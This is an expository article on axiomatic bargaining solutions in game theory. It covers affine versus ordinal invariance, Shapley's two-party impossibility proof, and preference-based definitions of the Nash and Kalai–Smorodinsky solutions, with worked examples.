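# Bargaining solutions that do not depend on how utilities are scaled, and what they offer for balancing competing objectives

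## Bargaining problems, utility scales and the standard solutions

In game theory, a bargaining problem arises when several parties can all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one compromise for every such problem. The parties may be people, firms or states, and the same mathematics applies when a designer has to trade off several objectives and treats each one as a party. To compare compromises, theorists use numbers called utilities to represent how much each party likes each outcome. These numbers depend partly on the parties' preferences and partly on the analyst's choice of scale. Much of bargaining theory is about how to separate the two, and whether a solution can depend on preferences alone.

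### Dividing one unit of a good

Most later work uses the model from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). In a simple example, two people, Ann and Ben, can divide one unit of some good. If Ann gets a share x, Ben can get at most 1 − x, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. We assume for now that each person's utility equals their share.

If we plot Ann's utility u₁ along one axis and Ben's utility u₂ along the other, the pairs they can reach fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). This triangle is the feasible set S. The corner (0, 0) is the disagreement point d, the utilities they get if they reach no agreement. The pair (S, d) is the bargaining problem. The sloping edge, where u₁ + u₂ = 1, is the Pareto surface, the set of feasible utility vectors at which no party can gain without another losing. Points inside the triangle leave some of the good unused.

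Nash assumed that S is bounded, includes its boundary and is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. Lotteries justify convexity. For example, if Ann and Ben toss a coin for the whole good, each has an expected utility of ½, halfway between winning and losing. The model also assumes that both people prefer at least one feasible point to disagreement, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain about. Either person can bring about d by refusing to agree, but they must both agree to reach any other point.

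A solution is a function f that assigns to each problem (S, d) one point f(S, d) in S. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two uses for such a function. Nash meant it to predict what rational bargainers would agree on. An arbitrator can instead use it to recommend an agreement, which is judged by whether it is a good compromise.

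On either reading, the model discards everything about the situation except S and d. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) illustrates this with two situations. In the first, two people divide four dollars in whole dollars, with lotteries allowed, and each values money at its face value. In the second, two people share four apples and four bananas. One values a bundle at half the number of fruits in it, the other at the square root of apples times bananas. Both situations produce the same triangle, with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so every solution of Nash's type must assign the same utilities in both. De Clippel objects to taking the restriction to S and d as a starting point, because nobody can easily say what it implies for actual goods and preferences, but does not call such solutions unappealing.

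### What a utility number means

On the weaker reading, a utility only represents a ranking of sure outcomes. Ann prefers half of the good to a quarter, and three quarters to half. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe that ranking, and so do 1, 10 and 11. Any increasing transformation of a correct utility is also correct, so the sizes of the gaps between the numbers have no meaning. Economists call such a utility ordinal.

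The stronger reading comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and Nash adopted it. Here the person ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Nash's illustration is a Mr. Smith, who may expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between them. If Smith's preferences over such prospects are complete, transitive and continuous, and if Smith is willing to swap equally good prospects inside a lottery, then some utility function satisfies

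u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

This equation gives meaning to the gaps between utilities. Suppose Smith is indifferent between a Buick for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of a Cadillac and a 30 percent chance of nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and the Cadillac has utility 1, the Buick must have utility 0.7. If the analyst instead assigns 10 to nothing and 30 to the Cadillac, the Buick must have utility 24. On every scale that satisfies the equation, the Buick is seven tenths of the way from nothing to the Cadillac. The analyst can choose only the zero and the unit, so the permitted changes of scale are the affine transformations that take u to au + b, with a positive.

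De Clippel points out, however, that a preference over lotteries is still only a ranking. Any increasing transformation of Smith's utility ranks the lotteries in the same order, even if the transformed utility of a lottery is no longer the average of its outcomes' utilities. The choice narrows to affine transformations only because we decide to use utilities that obey the averaging equation.

Neither reading allows anyone to compare Ann's numbers with Ben's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts both with a tradition in which utilities measure willingness to pay on a common scale, so it makes sense to add or equate two people's utilities. Rachmilevitch objects that this is adding "apples to oranges" under a von Neumann–Morgenstern reading.

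### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

Nash did not argue for a particular compromise directly. He wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one solution meets them all. His paper numbers three of them and builds the condition on scales into its account of utility. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states that one separately, as most later authors do. For two people the axioms are:

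- Pareto efficiency: if x and y are both feasible, and y₁ > x₁ and y₂ > x₂, then f(S, d) ≠ x. The bargainers do not stop at a point when both could do better.
- Symmetry: if S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), and d₁ = d₂, then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d). Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Affine invariance: let S′ and d′ be what S and d become when each uᵢ changes to aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with every aᵢ positive. Then fᵢ(S′, d′) = aᵢ fᵢ(S, d) + bᵢ.
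- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if T is a smaller feasible set inside S, with the same disagreement point, and f(S, d) lies in T, then f(T, d) = f(S, d). Removing options that nobody chose does not change the choice.

The literature calls the condition on scales either invariance or covariance, and both words describe the same property. The physical outcome, meaning who gets how much of the good, is invariant because it stays the same when the scales change, while the utility vector that describes it is covariant because it changes with them. Similarly, switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the reading but not the temperature. Osborne's lecture slides *ECO2030* (2018) derive covariance from invariance, arguing that because the outcome should not depend on how anyone represents the preferences, the solution has to "co-vary" with the representation. Safra and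 Samet observe in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* that the more transformations a solution covaries with, the fewer assumptions it requires about what the utility numbers mean.

The only solution that satisfies all four axioms is the feasible point, at least as good as d for both people, that maximizes the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

A small move along the Pareto surface raises the product when it increases one person's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. Percentages do not depend on units, so the unit of utility does not affect which point maximizes the product.

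Nash's proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms starts by choosing each person's zero and unit so that d is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, convexity would make the segment from it to (1, 1) feasible, and points on that segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So S lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and it fits inside a large enough square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two people. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution of the square. Since S lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), independence makes (1, 1) the solution of S as well, and affine invariance extends the result to the original units.

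Roth proved that the axioms still lead to the Nash solution if efficiency is replaced by the seemingly weaker requirement that each person end up strictly better off than at d. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow a family of weighted Nash rules, which raise each person's gain to a power pᵢ before multiplying. The powers add up to 1 and represent bargaining power. So affine invariance removes the need to choose units, but it does not by itself determine how much each party should count.

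Independence has drawn the most criticism. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, calls it "contraction independence", since the usual name presumes that the removed options were irrelevant. Nash himself had misgivings about it in 1953. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options may hurt one party's prospects in particular, which would seem to call for a change in the bargain.

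### Ideal points, equal gains and sums

A different set of four axioms for two-person problems, again with a unique solution, appeared in Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their rule uses the ideal point a, the vector giving each party the most it could get while the others stay at their disagreement utilities. Draw a straight line from d to a and take the last feasible point on it. There, every party has obtained the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

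(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂).

The rule keeps efficiency, symmetry and affine invariance, and replaces independence with individual monotonicity. This means that if the feasible set grows from S to T while the other party's ideal utility stays the same, party i must not end up worse off: fᵢ(T, d) ≥ fᵢ(S, d).

Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose S has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), with disagreement at (0, 0). Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75), where the product of gains is largest. Now suppose the set grows to T, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). The ideal point is still (1, 1), and for every level of Ann's utility, Ben can get at least as much in T as in S. Yet Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises both people's utilities from 0.75 to about 0.77.

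The egalitarian rule gives everyone the same gain over disagreement, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and makes that gain as large as possible. It goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), which treats equal gains as one case of gains in fixed proportions. The rule's distinguishing axiom is strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when more options become available. Formally, if S lies inside T and d is unchanged, then fᵢ(T, d) ≥ fᵢ(S, d) for every party i.

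The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails that test. Suppose a regulation stops Ben from taking more than half of the good. The ideal point is then (1, ½), and the rule gives Ann ⅔ and Ben ⅓. Without the regulation, the ideal point becomes (1, 1) and Ann's share falls to ½, even though every earlier division is still possible. The equal-gains rule gives each of them ½ in both cases, but it is not affine invariant. It treats a unit of Ann's utility as worth the same as a unit of Ben's, so changing one person's unit changes the division. Only the zero points can be chosen separately for each person without affecting the result.

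The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum u₁ + u₂ and rests on the same assumption about units. Like Nash's rule, it satisfies independence. Unlike the other three rules, it does not depend on the disagreement point, so f(S, d) = f(S, e) for any two disagreement points d and e. Kıbrıs notes that the sum can be largest at a point where someone does worse than with no agreement, unless the rule excludes such points from the start, and that several points may tie for the largest sum. Engineers apply a weighted version of this rule when they add up competing objectives with fixed weights, a method called scalarization.

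Nash's own barter example pulls the four rules apart. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each has a utility for every object, and the utility of a collection is the sum over its objects. In Nash's solution Bill hands over the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Applied to Nash's numbers, with lotteries allowed, the rules give these gains over no trade:

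| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | What happens to the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 5 | The trade just described |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | about 11.2 | about 5.3 | The same, but Jack keeps the knife with probability 0.14 |
| Egalitarian | 6.75 | 6.75 | The same, but Jack keeps the knife with probability 0.875 |
| Utilitarian | 14 to 20 | 4 to −2 | Jack gets the book; Bill gets the ball, box, pen, toy and knife; the rest can go to either |

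The whip, bat and hat are each worth 2 to both men, so moving them between the men leaves the utilitarian total at 18. If all three go to Bill, Jack ends up 2 units worse off than without a trade. Nash called the utility functions in the example arbitrary, so the egalitarian and utilitarian rows matter only to someone who accepts that Bill's units and Jack's are comparable.

### The equal split

These differences do not appear in Ann and Ben's triangle, where all the rules can select the equal split. With utility equal to share, the product of gains is x(1 − x), which peaks at x = ½. The ideal point is (1, 1), and the line to it from (0, 0) crosses the Pareto surface at (½, ½). Equal gains requires x = 1 − x, so x = ½. The utilitarian sum is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x, so all splits that use up the good are tied. A tie-breaking rule, such as taking the midpoint of the tied splits, can then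 select the equal one.

Kıbrıs obtains the same triangle from a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1, with payoffs 1 − t and t. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff at ½. Nash likewise found that bargainers who can pay each other, and whose utility is roughly linear in money, each take the same profit. These results all depend on utility being linear in the share, the tariff or the money. A monotone nonaffine transformation, such as taking a square root, preserves each person's ranking of the shares but can change the outcome under any of the four rules.

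## Ordinal invariance, and why two parties cannot have it

If Ann's utility only has to rank the possible shares, the share, its square root and its cube all work equally well. A bargaining solution is ordinally invariant if it selects the same agreement whichever of these scales the analyst uses. For two parties, such a solution must leave both at the disagreement point, give one of them everything, or select something they cannot reach.

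### The definition

Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, expresses ordinal invariance as a single equation. From here on, F is the solution and f is a change of scale, meaning a list (f₁, …, fₙ) of continuous increasing functions, one for each party. It turns the utility vector (u₁, …, uₙ) into (f₁(u₁), …, fₙ(uₙ)), and f(S) is the set we get by transforming every point of S. The solution F is ordinally invariant if, for every problem (S, d) and every f of this kind,

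F(f(S), f(d)) = f(F(S, d)).

On the left side, we change the scales and then solve the problem; on the right, we solve the problem and then convert the answer to the new scales. The two sides are equal when both give the same agreement. For example, suppose F selects (½, ½) when Ann's and Ben's utilities equal their shares. If we square Ann's utility and leave Ben's alone, Ann's utility from half the good becomes ¼, so F must select (¼, ½) in the new problem.

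Nash's condition on scales is the same equation, restricted to functions of the form fᵢ(u) = aᵢu + bᵢ. Every ordinally invariant solution is therefore affine invariant, but the converse does not hold. In both conditions, each party's function is chosen independently, so f₁ can stretch Ann's scale while f₂ compresses Ben's.

Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, argue that when utilities only rank outcomes, a solution should treat two problems alike if they differ only by increasing changes of scale. Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, argue on practical grounds that it is easier to find out how people rank outcomes than to measure how strongly they feel about them, and that solutions based on rankings can be more robust.

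Ordinal invariance requires a wider class of problems than Nash's. If we square Ann's utility, the straight Pareto surface u₁ + u₂ = 1 becomes the curve √u₁ + u₂ = 1, which bends towards the disagreement point, so the feasible set is no longer convex. Lotteries cannot restore convexity, because a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities only on some scales. Kıbrıs therefore drops convexity in the ordinal part of his survey and assumes only that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous.

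An increasing transformation of each party's utility maps the disagreement point, the ideal point and the efficient outcomes of the original problem to those of the new one. The standard solutions also rely on midpoints, products of gains or ratios of gains, which such transformations do not preserve.

### What a square root does to the division

Suppose Ann's utility is now the square root of the share x, while Ben's is still 1 − x. Ann still prefers more to less, and disagreement still gives both of them zero. Nash's rule maximizes √x(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

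(1 − x)/(2√x) = √x, so 1 − x = 2x and x = ⅓.

Ann's share falls from one half to one third. Each person's largest possible gain is still 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both people the same fraction of their largest gain, requires √x = 1 − x. Squaring both sides gives x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The egalitarian rule gives the same answer, since equal fractions of 1 are equal gains. The utilitarian sum √x + 1 − x is largest at x = ¼, whereas before the change every division had the same sum.

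If these utilities come from choices among lotteries, √x represents a more cautious Ann than x does, which may be a reason to change the division. If they only rank the shares, x and √x represent the same preferences.

Under Nash's rule, the change of scale has the same effect as a change in bargaining power. The product √x(1 − x) is largest at the same point as x^⅓(1 − x)^⅔, which a weighted Nash rule maximizes on the original scale when Ann has power ⅓ and Ben has power ⅔. More generally, if Ann's utility is xᵏ, Nash's rule gives her k/(k + 1) of the good, so she gets nine tenths when k = 9 and one tenth when k = 1/9. An analyst who may choose any increasing scale can therefore obtain any division in which both people get something, without changing the formula.

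Zhang and Zhang give an example in the other direction. Two players divide a cake, and the second player's utility is the square of the share. Nash's rule gives the first player 33.3 percent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 38.2 percent. If we replace the second player's utility by its square root, both rules give equal shares. The first two figures are for players who cannot use lotteries. If they could, and the utilities obeyed the averaging equation, both players would expect to do better by tossing a coin for the whole cake than under either of those divisions.

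### Which changes of scale leave each rule's outcome alone

Safra and Samet compare solutions by the set of transformations with which they covary. The table compares the standard rules this way and also lists Ann's share in the square-root example. It includes the Pareto set as a limiting case, since this is a set of outcomes rather than a single outcome.

| Rule | Changes of scale that do not affect the outcome | Ann's share after the square root |
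|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A separate zero for each party, but a common unit | 0.25 |
| Egalitarian | The same, and also any one increasing change common to all parties, if their disagreement utilities are equal | about 0.382 |
| Nash | A separate affine change for each party | about 0.333 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A separate affine change for each party | about 0.382 |
| The whole Pareto set | Any separate increasing changes | Any share from 0 to 1, as before |

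Neither the egalitarian rule nor Nash's rule allows every change of scale that the other does. The egalitarian rule allows some nonaffine changes if everyone's utility changes in the same way, while Nash's rule allows different units for different people. Safra and Samet describe the egalitarian rule as covariant with every common increasing change, but this is true in general only when the disagreement utilities are equal. Suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit of utility, and without an agreement Ann gets nothing and Ben gets 0.2. On the original scale, equal gains give Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.6. If we square both utilities, the condition for equal gains becomes x² = (1 − x)² − 0.04, where x is Ann's share on the original scale, and her share rises to 0.48.

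The utilitarian rule is sensitive even to a change in the units of one person's utility. If we double Ann's utility and leave Ben's alone, the sum becomes 1 + x, and the rule gives Ann everything. A common remedy is to rescale each utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Kıbrıs cites a 1999 paper by Dhillon and Mertens for a weighted sum that is affine invariant, and rescaling by the range is a rule of this type. But rescaling changes only the endpoints of a scale, not its shape between them, so it has no effect in the square-root example, where x and √x both already run from 0 to 1.

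Other affine-invariant rules have the same weakness. The equal-area rule, also in Kıbrıs's survey, selects the Pareto point where the feasible region better for Ann has the same area as the one better for Ben. Separate affine changes multiply both areas by the same number, so the areas stay equal. A square root stretches some parts of the feasible set more than others, and in this example it moves Ann's share from one half to about 0.355.

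### Shapley's proof

No formula can solve this problem for two parties. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the proof in 1969. In the preprint, *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967), he concluded that a theory of value for bargaining games needs cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the gaps between outcomes have meaning, because a ranking alone is not enough.

We can prove this with the original triangle, whose Pareto surface is the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. For utilities between 0 and 1, take the changes of scale

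f₁(u₁) = u₁² and f₂(u₂) = 1 − (1 − u₂)²,

and leave utilities outside that range unchanged. Both functions are increasing, and both map 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

On the Pareto surface, 1 − u₂ equals u₁, so the new utilities are u₁² and 1 − u₁². These add up to 1, so the new point is also on the line. For example, (0.8, 0.2) moves to (0.64, 0.36). Points below the line stay below it, and every point of the triangle is the image of some point of the triangle. So f(S) = S and f(d) = d, which means the transformed problem is the same as the original, even though individual agreements have moved along the line.

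Now let F be any ordinally invariant solution. Since the two problems are identical, F must give the same answer to both. Ordinal invariance also requires the second answer to be the transformed version of the first. Together, these give

F(S, d) = F(f(S), f(d)) = f(F(S, d)).

So the solution must be a point that f does not move. The equal split cannot be the solution, because f moves it to (¼, ¾). Ann's utility stays the same only if u₁ = u₁², so u₁ must be 0 or 1. Ben's stays the same only if 1 − u₂ = (1 − u₂)², so u₂ must also be 0 or 1. The only fixed points on the Pareto surface are therefore (1, 0), where Ann gets everything, and (0, 1), where Ben does.

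Kıbrıs presents the same argument with the inverse functions, which use square roots and move the equal split to about (0.71, 0.29). Neither version relies on lotteries. The published paper, *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, emphasizes this and adds that the argument does not exclude certain utility systems between cardinal and ordinal.

The contradiction arises even if feasible sets must be convex, as Nash required, because the triangle is convex both before and after the transformation.

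The impossibility arises because two rankings contain very little information about the divisions between the two extremes. For any division that gives both people something, both prefer it to disagreement, Ann prefers every division on one side of it, and Ben prefers every division on the other side. This is as true of a 90–10 split as of a 50–50 split. If we replace u² with uᵏ in the proof and choose a suitable k, we can move any such division to any other without changing the problem as a whole.

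Separate affine changes to each person's utility cannot map the triangle onto itself and move the equal split if the disagreement point stays fixed. Each person's disagreement and ideal utilities are then two fixed points, and, as Kıbrıs observes, an affine function with two fixed points must be the identity. A general increasing function can have the same two fixed points and take any increasing shape between them.

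Any two-party problem can be turned into the triangle by rescaling utilities if its Pareto surface is a continuous curve from Ann's best point to Ben's, along which one person's utility always falls as the other's rises. We first rescale Ann's utility to run from 0 to 1. Then, at each point on the curve, we replace Ben's utility with 1 minus Ann's new utility. This is an increasing transformation of Ben's utility, because he does better where Ann does worse. The new Pareto surface is the straight line u₁ + u₂ = 1. An ordinally invariant solution that gives Ann everything in the triangle must therefore also choose Ann's best point in all these problems.

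Safra and Samet give a different view of why two parties are a special case. The relation between a point and its ideal point is the same on every scale, so applying it repeatedly is a scale-independent way to search for the Pareto surface. In the triangle, the ideal point of (u₁, u₂) is (1 − u₂, 1 − u₁), so a sequence that starts at (0, 0) alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never gets closer to an agreement. With three or more parties, a related sequence converges to the Pareto surface.

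### The four solutions that remain

The function f has four fixed points in all, counting those off the Pareto surface, and each corresponds to one ordinally invariant solution. Safra and Samet list them and say what is wrong with each:

| Solution | Outcome in the triangle | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Always select the disagreement point | (0, 0) | Efficiency |
| Give Ann as much as possible while Ben stays at the disagreement utility | (1, 0) | Symmetry |
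| Give Ben as much as possible while Ann stays at the disagreement utility | (0, 1) | Symmetry |
| Select the ideal point | (1, 1) | Feasibility |

The two solutions that favour one person are known as dictatorial. They violate symmetry, but Kıbrıs notes that they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong monotonicity and ordinal invariance. They are also efficient in problems like the triangle, where neither person can gain along the Pareto surface without the other losing. Someone who judged solutions by counting axioms might rank them above Nash's rule.

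Giving up symmetry does not make a less extreme compromise possible. Like an equal split, a 60–40 split in Ann's favour changes under f, becoming 36–64, so no weighted Nash rule with positive powers is ordinally invariant. Giving up efficiency does not help either. If both people received a quarter of the good and threw the rest away, f would move the utilities from (¼, ¼) to (1/16, 7/16). By the version of the theorem in Kıbrıs's 2004 paper, no ordinally invariant solution for two parties always leaves both of them strictly better off than disagreement. This covers all these cases because it assumes neither symmetry nor efficiency.

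Lahiri (1989), in *The Impossibility of Anonymous Ordinal Solutions for two Person Bargaining Problems*, later replaced symmetry with anonymity and proved that efficiency, anonymity and invariance under ordinal transformations are incompatible. Anonymity means that if the parties swap positions in a problem, they also swap utilities in the solution. It applies to every problem, whereas symmetry applies only to problems that look the same after the swap. The triangle is one of those, so anonymity and efficiency together require (½, ½) there, but f moves that point. Lahiri's result is easier to accept as a conclusion about fairness than the one about strict gains, because anonymity excludes rules that depend on who is called party 1. The result leaves open whether a compromise that favours one party could be invariant, but Shapley's argument rules that out too.

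With more than two parties, a solution can be ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric. Kıbrıs reports that no such solution also satisfies Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. A nonaffine change of scale can turn S into a proper subset of S that still contains the chosen point. Independence then requires the solution to stay where it is, while ordinal invariance requires it to move with the scale. For efficient solutions, affine changes never cause this conflict.

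### What extra information makes possible

The economist Martin Shubik concluded in 1982 that a theory of two-party bargaining needs "something more than just an ordering of the bargainers' preferences" (quoted in Zhang and Zhang). The extra information can take several forms and need not be a full set of cardinal utilities.

One possibility is to compare the parties' gains. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) showed that any two-party solution meeting four conditions must equalize gains on some pair of ordinal utility scales. Two familiar conditions require that the parties never stop at a point where both could do better, and that both gain strictly from the agreement. The third, composition, concerns sequences of bargaining problems, and the fourth is called uniformity. Kıbrıs groups this theorem with later work by Roth on what follows from weakening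 the demand for ordinal invariance. The outcome still depends heavily on which scales are used to equalize gains. If Ann receives a share x of a good and Ben receives the rest, equalizing gains of x and 1 − x gives Ann half. If Ann's gain is measured as x² instead, Ann gets about 0.618 of the good. To defend either division, an arbitrator has to explain why gains on the scales behind it are comparable.

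A limited list of options can also supply the missing information. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist when the number of alternatives is finite. Suppose Ann and Ben can only divide the good in quarters and cannot use lotteries. There are five divisions, and the equal split ranks third for both people under any increasing change of scale. Shapley's transformation changes the utilities of the equal split to ¼ for Ann and ¾ for Ben, but it changes the utilities of other divisions too, so the transformed set of utilities differs from the original and the proof no longer applies.

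Cardinal information about one party may also be enough. Calvo Ramón and Peters (2005) study bargaining between the two kinds of party in *Bargaining with ordinal and cardinal players*. We can work out the effect for Ann and Ben directly. Suppose Ann's utility only ranks outcomes, while Ben's also measures the gaps between them. We can then apply any increasing change to Ann's scale, but only affine changes to Ben's. A change that maps the triangle and its disagreement point onto themselves must keep Ben's 0 and 1 fixed, so it cannot alter his scale. It cannot alter Ann's either, because each of Ben's utilities on the Pareto surface corresponds to exactly one of hers. Shapley's argument therefore no longer excludes any agreement.

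An efficient solution now exists that leaves both people better off. It gives Ben the utility halfway between disagreement and Ben's best possible outcome, and gives Ann whatever remains. If Ben's utility equals the share Ben receives, each person gets half of the good, whatever scale we use for Ann's utility. If Ben's utility is the square root of that share, Ben gets only a quarter, since √¼ = ½. In both cases, Ben is indifferent between the agreement and a coin toss for all or nothing.

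A rule that always gives Ben 30 percent, or 80 percent, of the largest possible gain would be just as invariant as the halfway rule. In two-party problems with a Pareto surface like the one described above, these fixed-fraction rules are the only efficient invariant rules. We can always choose Ann's scale so that the surface becomes a straight line, and Ben's zero and unit so that Ben's utility runs from 0 to 1. Every such problem then becomes the same triangle, and the rule's choice there fixes Ben's fraction in all of them. One cardinal utility makes a compromise possible, but invariance does not determine how much of the gain Ben should get.

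Under some conditions, bargainers who want efficient agreements cannot take the intensity of preferences into account. *Efficiency, durability and ordinality in 2-person bargaining with incomplete information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) considers two parties who each know privately how well they would do without an agreement, although both know that disagreement is inefficient. If the Pareto surface is a straight line, the outcome of any procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement cannot depend on these private disagreement utilities. Intuitively, if a procedure gave more to people with better alternatives, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate their own. The solution must therefore be ordinal in the sense that each party's expected utility from the procedure does not vary with the intensity of its preferences. This is compatible with Shapley's theorem because only the disagreement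 utilities are private here. The Pareto surface is known, so a procedure can select a particular point on it, such as half of the good for each person, without having to derive that point from two rankings.

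## Should a bargain ignore the curvature of utility?

For two parties, ordinal invariance rules out every compromise that a solution could find from their utilities alone. The case for imposing it rests on two premises:

1. A bargaining solution should depend only on what the parties can achieve and on their preferences.
2. Every increasing transformation of a party's utility represents the same preferences.

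If both premises are true, no increasing transformation of utilities should change the agreement. But the second premise is doubtful when people have preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Some critics also reject the first premise because they think an agreement should reflect how strongly people feel, how their gains compare, or what goods they are dividing.

### Curvature as attitude to risk

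Suppose Ann maximizes expected utility and can choose between 30 percent of the good for certain and a coin toss for all of it. If her utility is her share x, she takes the coin toss, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. If her utility is √x, she takes the 30 percent, since √0.3 is about 0.55 and the coin toss still has an expected utility of 0.5. The two utility functions give the same ranking of sure shares but imply different choices here, so they cannot both describe Ann.

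An experimenter can measure the curve by asking such questions, just as Mr. Smith's choices determined the utility of a Buick. On this reading, replacing x with √x changes the answers, so the second premise fails.

The premise holds if we transform the utilities of whole lotteries. This preserves how the lotteries are ranked, but a lottery's utility no longer equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A solution that depends only on preferences should ignore this change. Nash's formula seems to fail this requirement, because it multiplies utilities that do obey the averaging rule. But we can also define his solution without any utility numbers.

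### The Nash solution in terms of preferences

This definition comes from Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*. They describe a problem by its physical agreements, the disagreement event, and the two parties' preferences over lotteries. Write p·x for a lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and disagreement otherwise. An agreement y is the Nash solution if the following holds for every agreement x and every p:

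if one party prefers p·x to y, the other likes p·y at least as much as x.

The textbook chapter *The Nash Solution*, by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, explains this as an exchange of objections. One party demands x and backs the demand with steps that will cause a breakdown with probability 1 − p. The threat is credible if that party prefers the gamble p·x to the current agreement, y. The other party can resist if holding out for y, at the same risk of breakdown, is at least as good for them as accepting x.

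Suppose Ann's utility from a share x is √x, Ben's utility equals his share, and the proposal is an equal split. Ben demands 60 percent and accepts a 15 percent risk of breakdown. His threat is credible because his expected share is 0.51, more than the 0.5 he gets from the equal split. If Ann holds out for half, her expected utility is 0.85 × √0.5, or about 0.60, while giving in yields √0.4, or about 0.63. She therefore gives in, so the equal split is not the solution.

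Now suppose the proposal gives Ann one third. If Ben demands 75 percent, his threat is credible only if the chance of avoiding breakdown is above 0.889. Ann is willing to hold out whenever that chance is at least 0.866, so she can resist whenever his threat is credible. Each person can resist the other's credible threats in the same way, whatever the demand, so Ann's share in the Nash solution is one third.

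The general proof sets both utilities to zero at disagreement. Ben's demand for x is credible when p > u₂(y)/u₂(x), and Ann can resist it when p ≥ u₁(x)/u₁(y). She can resist every credible demand if u₁(x)/u₁(y) ≤ u₂(y)/u₂(x), which rearranges to u₁(x)u₂(x) ≤ u₁(y)u₂(y). So y must maximize the product of gains. Osborne and Rubinstein regard the product as a technical device and prefer the definition based on objections because that definition has a natural interpretation. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a bargainer who becomes more risk-averse never gets a better outcome.

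This version is invariant to how the parties' preferences over lotteries are represented. De Clippel explains why this does not contradict Shapley's theorem. The theorem applies to solutions that depend only on the set of feasible utilities, and de Clippel proves that such solutions still fail when people have preferences over lotteries. The restated Nash solution can also depend on which agreement produces which utilities.

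A ranking of sure agreements is not enough, because the parties must also be able to compare those agreements with gambles that may end in disagreement. Osborne and Rubinstein also assume that disagreement is the worst outcome for both parties, and that for every lottery there is a sure agreement that each party likes exactly as much as the lottery.

Their axioms are efficiency, symmetry and a revised independence condition. The revised condition requires the solution to stay the same if a party becomes more afraid of risking a breakdown to get something better than the solution, while its attitude to worse agreements does not change. De Clippel objects that this condition concerns changes in preferences, whereas Nash's concerned the removal of options. He also objects that the symmetry axiom is harder to interpret than equal treatment of the two people. His own version keeps Nash's condition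 and adds that preferences over unavailable outcomes should not matter.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, like Nash's, can be defined in terms of preferences. Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996) give such a definition in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions* and credit it to Rubinstein and colleagues. The rule selects the agreement that each person likes as much as a chance p of getting everything, with the same p for both. In Ann and Ben's case, p is about 0.618, and Ann gets about 0.382 of the good.

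Houba and colleagues apply both definitions to people who do not maximize expected utility. They suppose that each person values a chance p of a prize x at w(p)u(x), where the function w describes how the person weighs probabilities. Nash's solution then maximizes

u₁ raised to the power w₂′(1), times u₂ raised to the power w₁′(1),

where w′(1) is the slope of w at certainty. Only this slope matters, because a slightly larger share is worth only a slight risk of breakdown. Suppose Ann and Ben both value shares at face value, but Ann weighs a probability p as p/(2 − p), so a 90 percent chance counts as about 82 percent. Her slope at certainty is 2 and Ben's is 1, so the solution maximizes x(1 − x)² and Ann gets one third. This is the same share as with √x, even though her utility for shares is now a straight line. The curvature of u may therefore miss part of a person's attitude to risk.

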